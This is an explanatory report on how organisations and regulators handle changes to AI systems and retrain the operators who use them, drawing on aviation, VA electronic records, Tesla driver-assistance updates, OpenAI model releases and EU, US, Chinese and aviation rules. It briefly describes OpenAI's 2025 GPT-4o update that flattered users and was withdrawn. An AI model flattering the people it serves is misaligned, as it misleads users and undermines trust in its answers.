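Aircraft engineers know which parts and functions of the design they changed, so they can go through the affected systems and manoeuvres one at a time. Their list may still be incomplete. The differences tables omitted MCAS, for example, but it could have been listed because Boeing's engineers knew it existed.

An AI developer can list every number that changed inside a model, but the list would be useless to an operator because nobody can tell from it how the model will now answer a question about stroke patients. The developer has to ask the model questions to find out, and can ask only a small share of the possible ones. A form with 20 yes-or-no boxes has about a million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible 50-word requests. Most of those would be nonsense, but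 the rest are still far too many to test.

Testing a sample of requests is not enough, because language models don't reliably give similar answers to similar requests. A small change in wording can matter a great deal, and its effect can differ between versions, as it did when GPT-4 stopped responding to "think step by step". Aircraft software also has too many possible states to test completely, and an update meant to fix something else caused the 2026 navigation fault in the 737 MAX. But pilots give an aircraft a limited set of commands, and the software should respond to a given command the same way each time.

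A tool that reads one kind of scan and returns a score is much easier to compare with its predecessor than a general assistant is. For an assistant, a list of changes can only contain the differences people have found so far, in the kinds of work they have tried.

### A minimum record for each version

An organisation can keep a useful record without a research team. The record could fit on a page or two, with the test results attached.

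| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | The supplier's exact identifier, with a date if it has one, and when the organisation began and stopped using it |
| Setup | The system prompt, thresholds, reasoning setting, tools and permissions |
| Supplier's documents | Saved copies of the release notes, migration guide and safety report, with the date of each edition |
| Base version | The version staff last trained on, which may be older than the one just replaced |
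| Tests | The cases, the number of runs, and both versions' answers |
| Known differences | Which cases change, in which direction and how often, with an example of each |
| Gaps | Kinds of work that nobody has tested |
| People | Who learned of the changes, when, and how anyone checked that they understood |

The setup needs its own entry because a product can change while its model stays the same, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. The organisation may be unable to see some of a hosted product's settings, and it should record that too.

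A stroke example from Ferrario and Hatherley shows why the names matter. Four days after an update, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about it follows the tool's advice, and a patient who needed a transfer deteriorates. The supplier can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew what had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that users or their organisations acknowledge each notice. An acknowledgement proves only that somebody clicked a button, so for a dangerous change the hospital should also ask the doctor a question about it.

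Frontline staff need only the known differences that affect their own work, described in a few lines and shown at the point where they make the decision. They will also come across differences that the tests missed, so somebody has to collect their reports, check them against the saved answers and add the confirmed ones to the record.

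## How should a new version be introduced?

An organisation that stages a new version should start where a mistake would do the least harm, and expand the rollout only when both the software and the people using it are performing well. Suppliers often stage their releases too, but mainly to find faults in the software.

### Five stages

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the rollout | Operators and the two versions |
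|---|---|---|---|
| The new version runs unseen beside the old | Cases where the two differ, and which one was right | A serious new error, or more differences than staff can review | Operators see only the old version |
| A trained pilot group uses it | Check results, errors in real work, and what people misunderstand | A failed check on a dangerous difference, or harm nobody expected | The group uses only the new version, with the old one as a backup |
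| A limited share of users gets it | Serious errors, compared with people still on the old version | A clearly worse error rate, or one severe event that nobody can explain | People who hand work to each other switch together |
| Use widens | The same errors, and whether each new group has trained | An open serious fault, or a group that is not ready | Anyone who works in both places trains on both versions, and the screen shows which is running |
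| The system gets more authority | How often operators correct it, and how many errors they miss | More missed errors than the organisation agreed to accept | Everyone on a shift works with the same level of authority |

In the first stage, the new version receives real inputs but nobody acts on its output. This would have exposed the change of dose unit in the invented infusion pump, because the same entry would have produced different doses in the old and new versions. This stage works less well for a system that holds a conversation, because if the new version would have asked a customer a different question, nobody knows what the customer would have answered.

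The pilot group shows how people use the new version. Volunteers are convenient but tend to be enthusiasts, so the group should also include staff who are attached to the old version. A few of them could try the new version on a simulator before any training, as aircraft pilots do in the FAA's T1 and T2 tests, to reveal which old habits cause trouble.

The limited release can catch faults too rare for a small group to meet. How much harm it prevents depends on how long a fault takes to come to light:

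people harmed before discovery = cases per day × share on the new version × fault rate × days to discovery.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, a fault harms one patient in 1,000, and each harm takes a week to discover. If the new version is released to everyone at once, the fault harms 10,000 × 0.001 × 7 = 70 patients before anyone knows. If it is released to 5% of users, the fault harms three or four in that week. But if the organisation waits only two days at 5% and then releases the version to everyone, the fault harms about 51. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to show, which may be minutes for a crashed program and months for a missed referral.

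The organisation should expand the system's authority last, because operators catch fewer errors once the system acts without their approval. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the system is ready, since a clerk who approves everything also produces a high rate. The organisation can test the clerk by planting known mistakes in the drafts and removing any the clerk misses before they reach a customer. Suppose a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, or 60%, and corrects 6 real ones in 1,000 drafts. The drafts then probably contained about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real mistakes, of which about four went out.

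### Timing the stages to training

A software company that releases an update to 5% of its users usually picks them at random, which allows a fair comparison with the rest. If a hospital did the same, about one nurse in twenty would get the new version. That nurse would have no colleague to ask, and the next shift might take over a patient without knowing that the software differed. Switching a whole ward at once makes training and handovers much easier, although the comparison is weaker because wards differ in other ways.

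The supplier can also move to the next stage as soon as its measurements look good, but operators need a date. If a hospital has 1,200 staff and can train 200 a week, a single launch leaves the first group waiting about six weeks between training and use. With three launches of 400 people each, nobody waits much longer than two weeks, but the hospital has both versions running for a month, which adds confusion. Fresher training is probably worth that confusion when the change affects skills that people must practise, but probably not when a short notice would do.

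### The Veterans Affairs record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than 9 million veterans, is replacing a record system that has run for over 30 years. Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, supplies the new one. VA launched it at a single medical centre in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020.

VA OIG's *Training Deficiencies with VA's New Electronic Health Record System* (2021), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reports that staff had learned which buttons to press but not how to do their jobs with the new system. The practice system didn't closely match the real one, and some people took the wrong course because VA had recorded their roles incorrectly. The official in charge of preparing staff admitted that her team had underestimated how ingrained the old system's ways of working were. After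 two to three months of use, only 5% of survey respondents were positive about all four core functions the survey covered. The survey recorded opinions during a pandemic, so it can't show how well people used the system.

VA required staff to score at least 80% on a test at the end of each training module before they could use the system. When inspectors asked for the results, officials told them that staff had passed 89% of the tests within three attempts. An earlier draft had put the figure at 44%. Contractors had removed every failed test from the calculation, according to VA OIG's *Senior Staff Gave Inaccurate Information to OIG Reviewers* (2022). The inspectors blamed carelessness and found no intent to mislead.

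Officials calculated both figures only after the inspectors' request in December 2020, so neither could have stopped the launch. Requiring a pass wouldn't have been much of a barrier either, because people could retake the same test, and one person had taken it 29 times. Months before the launch, the Spokane director and a senior health official had warned about the training and asked for an assessment of whether the site was ready, but the office running the programme resisted.

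The most serious documented harm came from a change in how the system handled invalid orders. In the old system, a doctor who entered an invalid order got an alert and couldn't sign it. The new system offered some destinations that didn't match the order, accepted the signature and sent the order to a holding area, the "unknown queue", without telling the doctor. Doctors used to the old system had good reason to think a signed order had been delivered. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) reports more than 11,000 such orders by June 2021.

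The VA's reviewers linked the queue to 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one, a follow-up psychiatric order for a homeless patient at risk of suicide disappeared. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and went into hospital. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

VA's deputy secretary blamed the unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as mistakes in data entry, but that is a weak defence when the menu includes the wrong choice and the screen makes the order look complete. He also said that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together, but the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about it before the launch. Without that information, even a good training course could not have covered the queue.

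Starting with one site limited the damage, since no other VA hospital had the new system for nearly a year and a half. Staff also reported lost orders within four days. VA paused further launches in 2021 to work on the problems, but VA OIG (2024) told Congress that leaders then chose to launch at four more centres despite knowing that users were still having difficulties. Those launches took place between March and June 2022. On 23 June an official told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors found 522 when they looked that morning.

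The hospitals still on the old system were not entirely protected. VA OIG found that a coding error had sent them inaccurate medication and allergy information from sites on the new one. According to VA OIG's *Monthly Highlights February 2024* (2024), about 250,000 veterans might not have known that they faced a possible risk if they went to one of those hospitals. This figure counts people exposed to the risk, and far fewer may have been harmed. Staff on the old system had no obvious reason to distrust the information they saw, so stopping rules need to cover users of the old version too.

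VA halted further launches in April 2023, except at a hospital it shares with the military. By then the first five sites had experienced 360 outages, severe slowdowns and faults, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). The new system kept running at those five sites while VA worked on it.

### The restart in 2026

VA resumed the rollout of its new electronic medical record system on 11 April 2026 at four Michigan health systems. Military Times' *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (2026) reports that the hospitals told patients to expect fewer appointments and had trainers on hand. Fewer appointments give staff time to work slowly, which is as much a part of retraining as the course. In VA's *The RoundUP* (2026), a department newsletter, staff credit "super users", colleagues with extra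 training who help others as they work. Spokane's staff had also relied on super users, but largely because the supplier's coaches were unavailable or not much help.

VA now installs one standard electronic health record system instead of customising it for each hospital (MeriTalk, *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments*, 2026). This makes it easier to reuse training and move staff between sites, but any fault in the standard version will reach every site. By 24 October VA had launched the system at 13 hospitals, and it plans 26 more in 2027.

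The early results look better. In MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence says there have been no critical patient safety issues since the restart and that VA watches the order queues more closely. VA officials also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their targets. But GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* notes that a survey of users was unfinished in November.

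VA hasn't yet shown that its retraining works. Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testified for the auditors that as of August VA had not carried out their recommendations to confirm that better training had been effective, to raise staff readiness scores before further launches, or to commission an independent assessment. Oliverio (2026), in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning about inadequate training and unresolved clinical problems. The schedule is a better reason for caution than this unproven claim, because the 2026 launches came roughly two months apart and a lost appointment can take longer than that to harm a patient. Monitoring the queues closely should reveal that fault sooner, but not one that nobody knows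 to look for.

VA has been less careful with some of its AI. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes an inspector general's finding that clinical staff were using two general chat tools without a system for detecting patterns of error. VA was also piloting a tool that drafts notes from consultations, and users of that tool had a way to report problems. The inspectors wanted similar protection for the chat tools, and VA accepted their recommendations. Without that protection, VA could not apply a stopping rule after updating a chat tool, because nobody would be counting the errors.

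### Driver-assistance updates

Carmakers can update software overnight in cars whose drivers have had no formal training on it. In autumn 2021, Tesla began giving more of the customers who had paid for its "Full Self-Driving" software access to a test version, which steers on city streets while the driver supervises. It started with those with the highest Safety Score, a rating the car calculates from measures such as hard braking and following distance. Tesla gradually lowered the required score, and in November 2022 it opened the test version to every buyer in North America who asked.

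The score may well have identified people who would supervise the software attentively, but it didn't measure whether they knew where the software fails, which even a careful driver can badly misjudge.

In October 2021 a fault in the limited release of version 10.3 caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla restored the previous version within about a day and soon released a corrected one. Its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator covered 11,704 cars, a small fraction of the Teslas on the road.

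Some carmakers require drivers to complete training before they use a new function. When the Chinese company XPeng introduced its motorway navigation system in 2021, drivers had to watch a tutorial and pass a test before they could switch it on. This is close to Level B in the FAA's method, and it suits facts such as which roads the system works on. A quiz can't teach the skill of taking over in time when the car misreads a junction. Someone who hasn't taken the test may also drive the car.

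No carmaker seems to have published a comparison of crashes or late takeovers between drivers who had to pass a quiz and similar drivers who didn't. The AAA Foundation's study of adaptive cruise control indirectly supports thorough training, but a short touchscreen quiz may be closer to the study's nominal training, which helped drivers less than six months of using the system did.

Letting users decline or reverse an update can also undo its effect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received it. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the change and could easily reverse it. Two cars with the same software could therefore behave differently, and someone who borrowed one would have to check its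 settings to know what to expect.

### Three OpenAI releases

OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it, then withdrew it in April 2025. According to the company, its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

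The testers' doubts were the most useful result OpenAI had, but no rule gave them weight in the release decision. User approval was also a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like it. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' judgements block a release even when the metrics are good, and that it will add an early testing stage for volunteers. Both changes are sensible, although volunteers may like a flattering model as much as other users do.

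On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the menu at the same time. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's manner and others because they had built their work around the old models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and later called the sudden removal a mistake. He also said that the part of the product that chooses how much reasoning a question needs had failed for some of the launch period, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Many people therefore began forming their mental model of GPT-5 from a version that wasn't working properly.

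Developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface could keep using the old ones, so a company with its own software had time to compare versions and train its staff. People doing the same work in ChatGPT didn't have that time. Offering both models there for a few weeks would have given it to them, though it would have caused some confusion about which to use. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice, which is enough time to save some old answers but little time to retrain a department.

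OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more cautiously. On 3 September 2026, it gave a limited set of organisations access and said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model over the coming days. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, so the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. Unlike the GPT-5 launch, this release staged both who may use the model and what it may do.

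These stages were a response to the danger of misuse and make sense for that purpose, but they did little for an employer whose staff already used an earlier model. A few days is long enough to find out whether the service breaks under load, but a hospital could hardly test Astra on its own cases, record the differences and train its staff in that time. The hospital would have to keep its staff on the earlier model until it was ready, if the supplier allowed that.

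### When to roll back

A rollback is safest in the first hours, before many operators have adapted. Suppose the invented hospital trains its nurses to type 1 instead of 5 on the updated pump, then finds a fault three months later and restores the old software overnight. A nurse who types 1 the next morning gives the patient 1 milligram an hour, a fifth of the intended dose. Nurses who joined after the update have never used the old version, so they need more than a reminder.

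After the first few days, the hospital should treat a rollback as another update, with a list of differences, training and a check. If the fault is dangerous, the hospital may have to restore the old version before doing any of that. Even then, it should at least describe the change on the screen where nurses enter the dose and have a second person check each entry until the nurses have practised.

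An organisation can stop a bad rollout without restoring the old version. VA halted new launches but left the new record system running at the first five sites. Switching those sites back would presumably have meant transferring the newer records and retraining staff again, but keeping the new system left patients exposed to its faults while VA fixed them. An organisation can also reduce the system's authority. If an assistant starts sending customers wrong answers, the company can keep the new version but require a clerk to approve its replies again, so that staff don't have to relearn how it behaves. This works only if the company still has enough clerks and they have checked replies recently enough to be good at it.

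An organisation also needs to be able to go back to the old version, and if the model is hosted, this depends on the supplier. A hospital that plans a two-month rollout should find out beforehand whether the supplier will keep the old model running for at least that long. If not, the hospital needs another way to do the work, such as a manual procedure, and staff who have practised it.

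## What do the rules require when an AI system changes?

Most rules on AI systems require the manufacturer to reassess a product after a large enough change and to give users some information about the change. Few require retraining those users, and hardly any require testing them afterwards. The rules can be compared by which changes trigger a new assessment, who has to hear about a change, who has to retrain, and whether anyone checks the retraining.

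### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, imposes its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include software that employers use to choose staff and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

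The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system to repeat this procedure after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley's example of a change of purpose is a tool that used to support a decision and now makes it automatically.

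Providers of systems that keep learning after sale can avoid repeated assessments by planning the changes in advance. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the original assessment covered them. Without this exception, a provider that retrains its tool every month might need a new assessment every month, and would probably retrain it less often.

But a change that stays within the planned limits can still mislead a user. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining, a revised data process or a new screen can change how much people should rely on a system without triggering a new assessment. The law then treats it as the same system, although the operator's mental model of it may be wrong.

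Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, how people should supervise it and any changes planned in advance. A hospital that reads them should learn that a tool may change, and within what limits. Because the instructions are written before the sale, the hospital can't use them to find out when a change has actually happened, and the Act does not expressly require a notice to each user when a permitted update arrives.

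Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the closest the Act comes to setting a qualification for operators. It makes most sense as a continuing duty, since an update can put an operator's training out of date. However, the Act does not explicitly require retraining after an update, or specify how much would be enough or how to test it.

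A provider may also have to train the deployer's staff, because Article 9, on managing risks, lists training for deployers among the measures a provider should take where appropriate. Training could be useful after an update, since the provider usually knows most about what it changed, but "where appropriate" leaves the provider a lot of room to offer none.

Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that a deployer that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data may therefore have to carry out a new conformity assessment as well as train its doctors.

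### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as employment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
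| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In October 2026, the duty to assign competent people to supervise a high-risk system does not yet apply to anyone. The Article 4 duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. It covers every provider and deployer, whatever the system's level of risk, except for some products that fall mainly under sector laws.

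The Omnibus weakened that duty too. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The old duty was already one of effort, as "best extent" shows, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, overstates the change when it describes a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Still, the amendment removed a standard, the "sufficient level", against which someone could have compared an employee whose knowledge was out of date.

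The lawmakers' reason was the burden on smaller companies, and a shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails probably doesn't need a training programme. Literacy training is also poorly suited to most updates. An employee can know how language models work, and that they make mistakes, without knowing that last week's version started making them in a different kind of case.

High-risk systems already on sale when the new dates arrive are exempt from most of the Act until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The preamble limits the exemption to systems whose design "remains unchanged", while the article allows any change that is not significant. Retraining a model on newer data could be a change that the article allows but the preamble does not. A provider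 that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to describe such an update as minor, much as Boeing had a reason to describe MCAS as part of an existing function.

The gap is larger for machinery and aircraft. The Act leaves most requirements for these products to their own sector laws, and the Omnibus specifies which of the Act's requirements those laws should reflect. For machinery, the list includes the product requirements, the manufacturer's quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but not Article 26. For aviation, the Commission must consider only the product requirements. These include designing a system so that people can supervise it, but not the deployer's duty to choose competent people.

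Other laws partly fill this gap. Aviation has its own licensing and training rules. For factory workers, the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to provide training when they introduce or change equipment or bring in new technology. This is better than the AI Act in one respect, because the change itself triggers the training. But the directive concerns safety and health at work, so it would more clearly cover a robot arm that now moves differently than software that now rejects different job applicants.

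The Omnibus also added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines. The guidelines could explain that competence means competence on the current version, and suggest when a deployer should test for that competence. They would not bind deployers as the Act does, but a hospital's managers, and anyone investigating an accident there, could compare the hospital's training with specific guidance.

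### Medical devices in the United States

A medical device manufacturer normally must send a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device.

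The August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests each new version must pass, and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect each other. An earlier form of the scheme, which Ferrario and Hatherley describe from 2021 sources, included only the expected changes and the methods for making them.

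A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model on data from more patients or make it work with another brand of scanner. The changes should generally keep the device within its original intended use, so a plan for a tool that finds strokes could not turn it into one that finds tumours. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

A plan can protect patients from a bad model and still leave doctors unprepared for a good one. In an invented example, a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a screening tool as long as it detects at least 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears at least 85% of those without it. The old version manages 92% and 90%, and the new one 95% and 86%. Among 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the results are:

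| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 92 | 95 |
| False alerts | 190 | 266 |
| All alerts | 282 | 361 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 33% | 26% |

The new version finds three more sick patients and meets both conditions, so it needs no new submission. But doctors now get 28% more alerts, and a smaller share of them are correct. If doctors decide the tool has become unreliable and start dismissing its alerts, patients could easily lose the benefit of the update. Doctors need to know that the manufacturer accepted more false alerts in order to miss fewer cases.

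The FDA's guidance recommends that the labelling, including the instructions for use, explain that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labelling to describe the change, how users will learn about it, and the device's current performance. The 2022 law also allows the FDA to require labelling that users need to use the device safely as it changes, and notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

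The revised labelling would give doctors the figures for the new version, but the hospital still has to make sure they read it and decide whether reading is enough. The FDA mainly regulates the manufacturer and the device, and an authorised plan does not by itself require a hospital to retrain or test its staff.

### Cars

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. The carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process for managing updates. For each update, it must assess whether the change affects any system covered by the vehicle's official approval. If it does, the carmaker may need to extend the approval or get a new one. An identification number for the approved software lets inspectors check which software a car is running.

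This regulation is unusually specific about informing users. Before an over-the-air (wireless) update, the car's owner or driver must be told the update's purpose, how it will change the car's functions, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, they must be told whether it succeeded and what it changed, including any changes to the manual.

This resembles the FAA's Level A, a written notice without a test. Such a notice should be enough for a new parking display. But the person who approves the update may not be the next to drive the car, and the regulation doesn't require that other drivers see the notice.

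UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer to provide clear information about what the system can and can't do. Monitoring is useful after an update because it works even if the driver hasn't read any of that information. But like Tesla's Safety Score, it doesn't show whether an attentive driver knows where the system fails.

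The United States does not apply these regulations. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator can act afterwards through recalls, as it did with Tesla.

China puts more weight on controlling the updates themselves. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator tightened oversight of over-the-air updates to vehicles. Carmakers must file updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update alters the technical specifications the ministry approved, the carmaker must first get the approval changed. Updates that add automated driving need the ministry's permission. A mandatory national standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

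In April 2025 the ministry also called carmakers to a meeting and told them to test driver-assistance functions thoroughly before release and to update them less often. Reuters reported that carmakers would no longer be able to try out and improve such functions on customers' cars without approval. Fewer updates give drivers longer to learn each version. None of the other vehicle rules gives them this extra time. But a carmaker may save up several changes and release them together, so that drivers have more to learn at once. Approval could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault unless the authorities make an exception for it.

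### Weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and some less autonomous ones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

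If the department changes such a weapon after its initial operational tests, it has to test the weapon again. The directive calls for regression tests of the software to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and before use. A large enough change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings can require a new review.

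The directive's training duty is better suited to behaviour changes than anything in the AI Act. The armed services must establish training, procedures and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can do and where it fails in realistic conditions. The phrase "realistic conditions" should rule out a slides-only course. But a periodic review can come months after an update. The directive also doesn't expressly connect the regression tests with the training, although operators need to practise with any new operating state engineers discover, and it sets no standard test for operators after a software change.

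In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War, with the goal of making the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. The strategy itself did not change the directive's training requirements, so a weapon covered by the directive still needs testing and trained operators, even if its new model is only a month old.

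The 30-day aim could still make those duties harder to meet. If testing takes 20 days, the trainers have ten days to learn what has changed, prepare a course and teach it. The aim also applies to much more than weapons. An analyst might use a general language model to summarise intelligence that a commander later relies on to choose a target. The model would probably not count as a weapon system, so the directive would not require anyone to retrain the analyst when the model changed.

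### AI in European aviation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA also released a concept paper, a guidance document that extends its work to advanced automation.

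Under the draft rules, certified systems may not learn while in service, EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers must train each new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented process, while organisations monitor the system in use for any decline. Because each version has a date and a record, retraining operators is much easier to arrange than it would be for a model that changes a little every day.

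Training for end users, such as pilots and controllers, is less settled. EASA told Halldale that explainable systems and human-centred design would help operators understand a system's limits and step in safely, and that its framework also addresses expertise within the industry and the authorities. These points cover product design and organisational competence, but not how much practice a pilot needs after an update. EASA went further in its 2024 concept paper, asking organisations to adapt their training to AI and those operating AI systems to ensure that end users' licences and certificates took account of AI.

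The second proposal would be the natural place to make this a rule, since EASA intends it to connect the general standards with existing aviation law. But guidance can already bind particular companies. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that the agency was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a specific design.

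The existing European method of grading differences already applies when a manufacturer adds or changes an AI function on an aircraft, so pilots can get retraining without waiting for the AI rules. As with MCAS, the method works only if the manufacturer lists the function. Ground workers may have no such protection when their planning software changes.

### Binding duties and guidance

| Rules | Binding duties | Guidance, proposals and policy aims | Check on operators after an update |
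|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Measures to support AI literacy now; from December 2027 or August 2028, reassessment after a substantial modification, instructions for use, and competent people to supervise | Commission guidelines on deployers' duties | No test specified |
| US medical devices | A new submission for a significant change, unless an authorised plan covers it | The FDA's advice on what a plan should contain and what users should learn | None under the plan |
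| UN vehicle rules, where countries apply them | A certified update process, renewed approval where needed, information for users, and monitoring of drivers' attention | | No test of what drivers know |
| Chinese vehicle rules | Filing of updates, and approval for some of them | The ministry's call for fewer updates | No general test |
| US weapons directive, binding within the department | Retesting after changes, senior review for some weapons, and training with periodic review | The aim of adopting new models within 30 days | No standard test |
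| European aviation | Graded training, checking and currency for pilots; approved courses for controllers where a safety assessment calls for them | EASA's AI proposals and concept papers | Yes for pilots, at the levels that call for a check, and for controllers who take a course |

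## Could tiered retraining work for AI systems?

Tiered retraining could probably work when an AI tool does one job and the staff using it is stable, but nobody seems to have tried it. Researchers have proposed parts of such a scheme, but they haven't graded updates by how much training each one needs.

The clearest advice to retrain operators after an update comes from Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021). In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, they advised US national security agencies to give operators refresher training at regular intervals, when a system moves to a new setting, and when its developer revises the model with new data. They warned that a revision may introduce behaviour "unfamiliar to human operators". They also wanted operators to practise in realistic situations and to learn basic measures of error, such as how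 often a system misses what it should find. As evidence for retraining after a revision, they cited the assembly-line study by Bansal and colleagues, which Horvitz co-authored. All 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved a final report that included a version of this advice. The advice treats every revision alike, so it doesn't help a manager decide between a one-page notice and a day in a simulator.

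*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) borrows a rule from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use when they certify aircraft systems. The rule covers when a tool's earlier approval still holds. If nothing has changed, the tool keeps its approval. If only its surroundings have changed, it keeps the approval provided the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must qualify it again, although an analysis of the change can limit the work. An edit of any size counts as a change to the tool if it affects whether engineers can rely on the tool's output for its approved purpose.

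For operators, the same rule would mean that an update suspends their qualification until somebody shows that their training still fits. Zietsman applies the rule only to the written instructions that govern AI systems, such as system prompts. None of the 34 documents in Zietsman's sample stated when it should be reviewed. Zietsman designed the scoring method and admits that this makes the results partly circular, but whether a document has a review date is easy to check.

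### Grading an update to an X-ray tool

The following example and its levels are invented, and no regulator has endorsed them. A hospital uses an AI tool that examines chest X-rays as they arrive and flags any that may show a collapsed lung. Radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival unless they decide to take a flagged one early. An update makes four changes to the tool. The supplier announces three of them, and the hospital discovers the fourth, a new type of error, by running both versions on old X-rays.

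| Change | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The list of waiting X-rays moves from the left of the screen to the right | A: a notice with a picture | A: none |
| The tool flags an X-ray at 70% suspicion instead of 60% | B: a short tutorial with examples | B: a quiz |
| The tool misses some collapsed lungs that the old version caught, in patients who were lying down | C: practice on old X-rays, with feedback | C: a fresh set of X-rays, some of this kind |
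| The tool can reorder the list, putting the X-rays it suspects first | D: a simulated shift | D: another simulated shift, with an urgent case that the tool has put near the bottom |

The new layout fits Level A because a radiologist who never opened the notice would still find the list within seconds. If the flag had moved instead, Level A would be too low, because a radiologist who saw no flag in the old place could conclude that the tool had found nothing.

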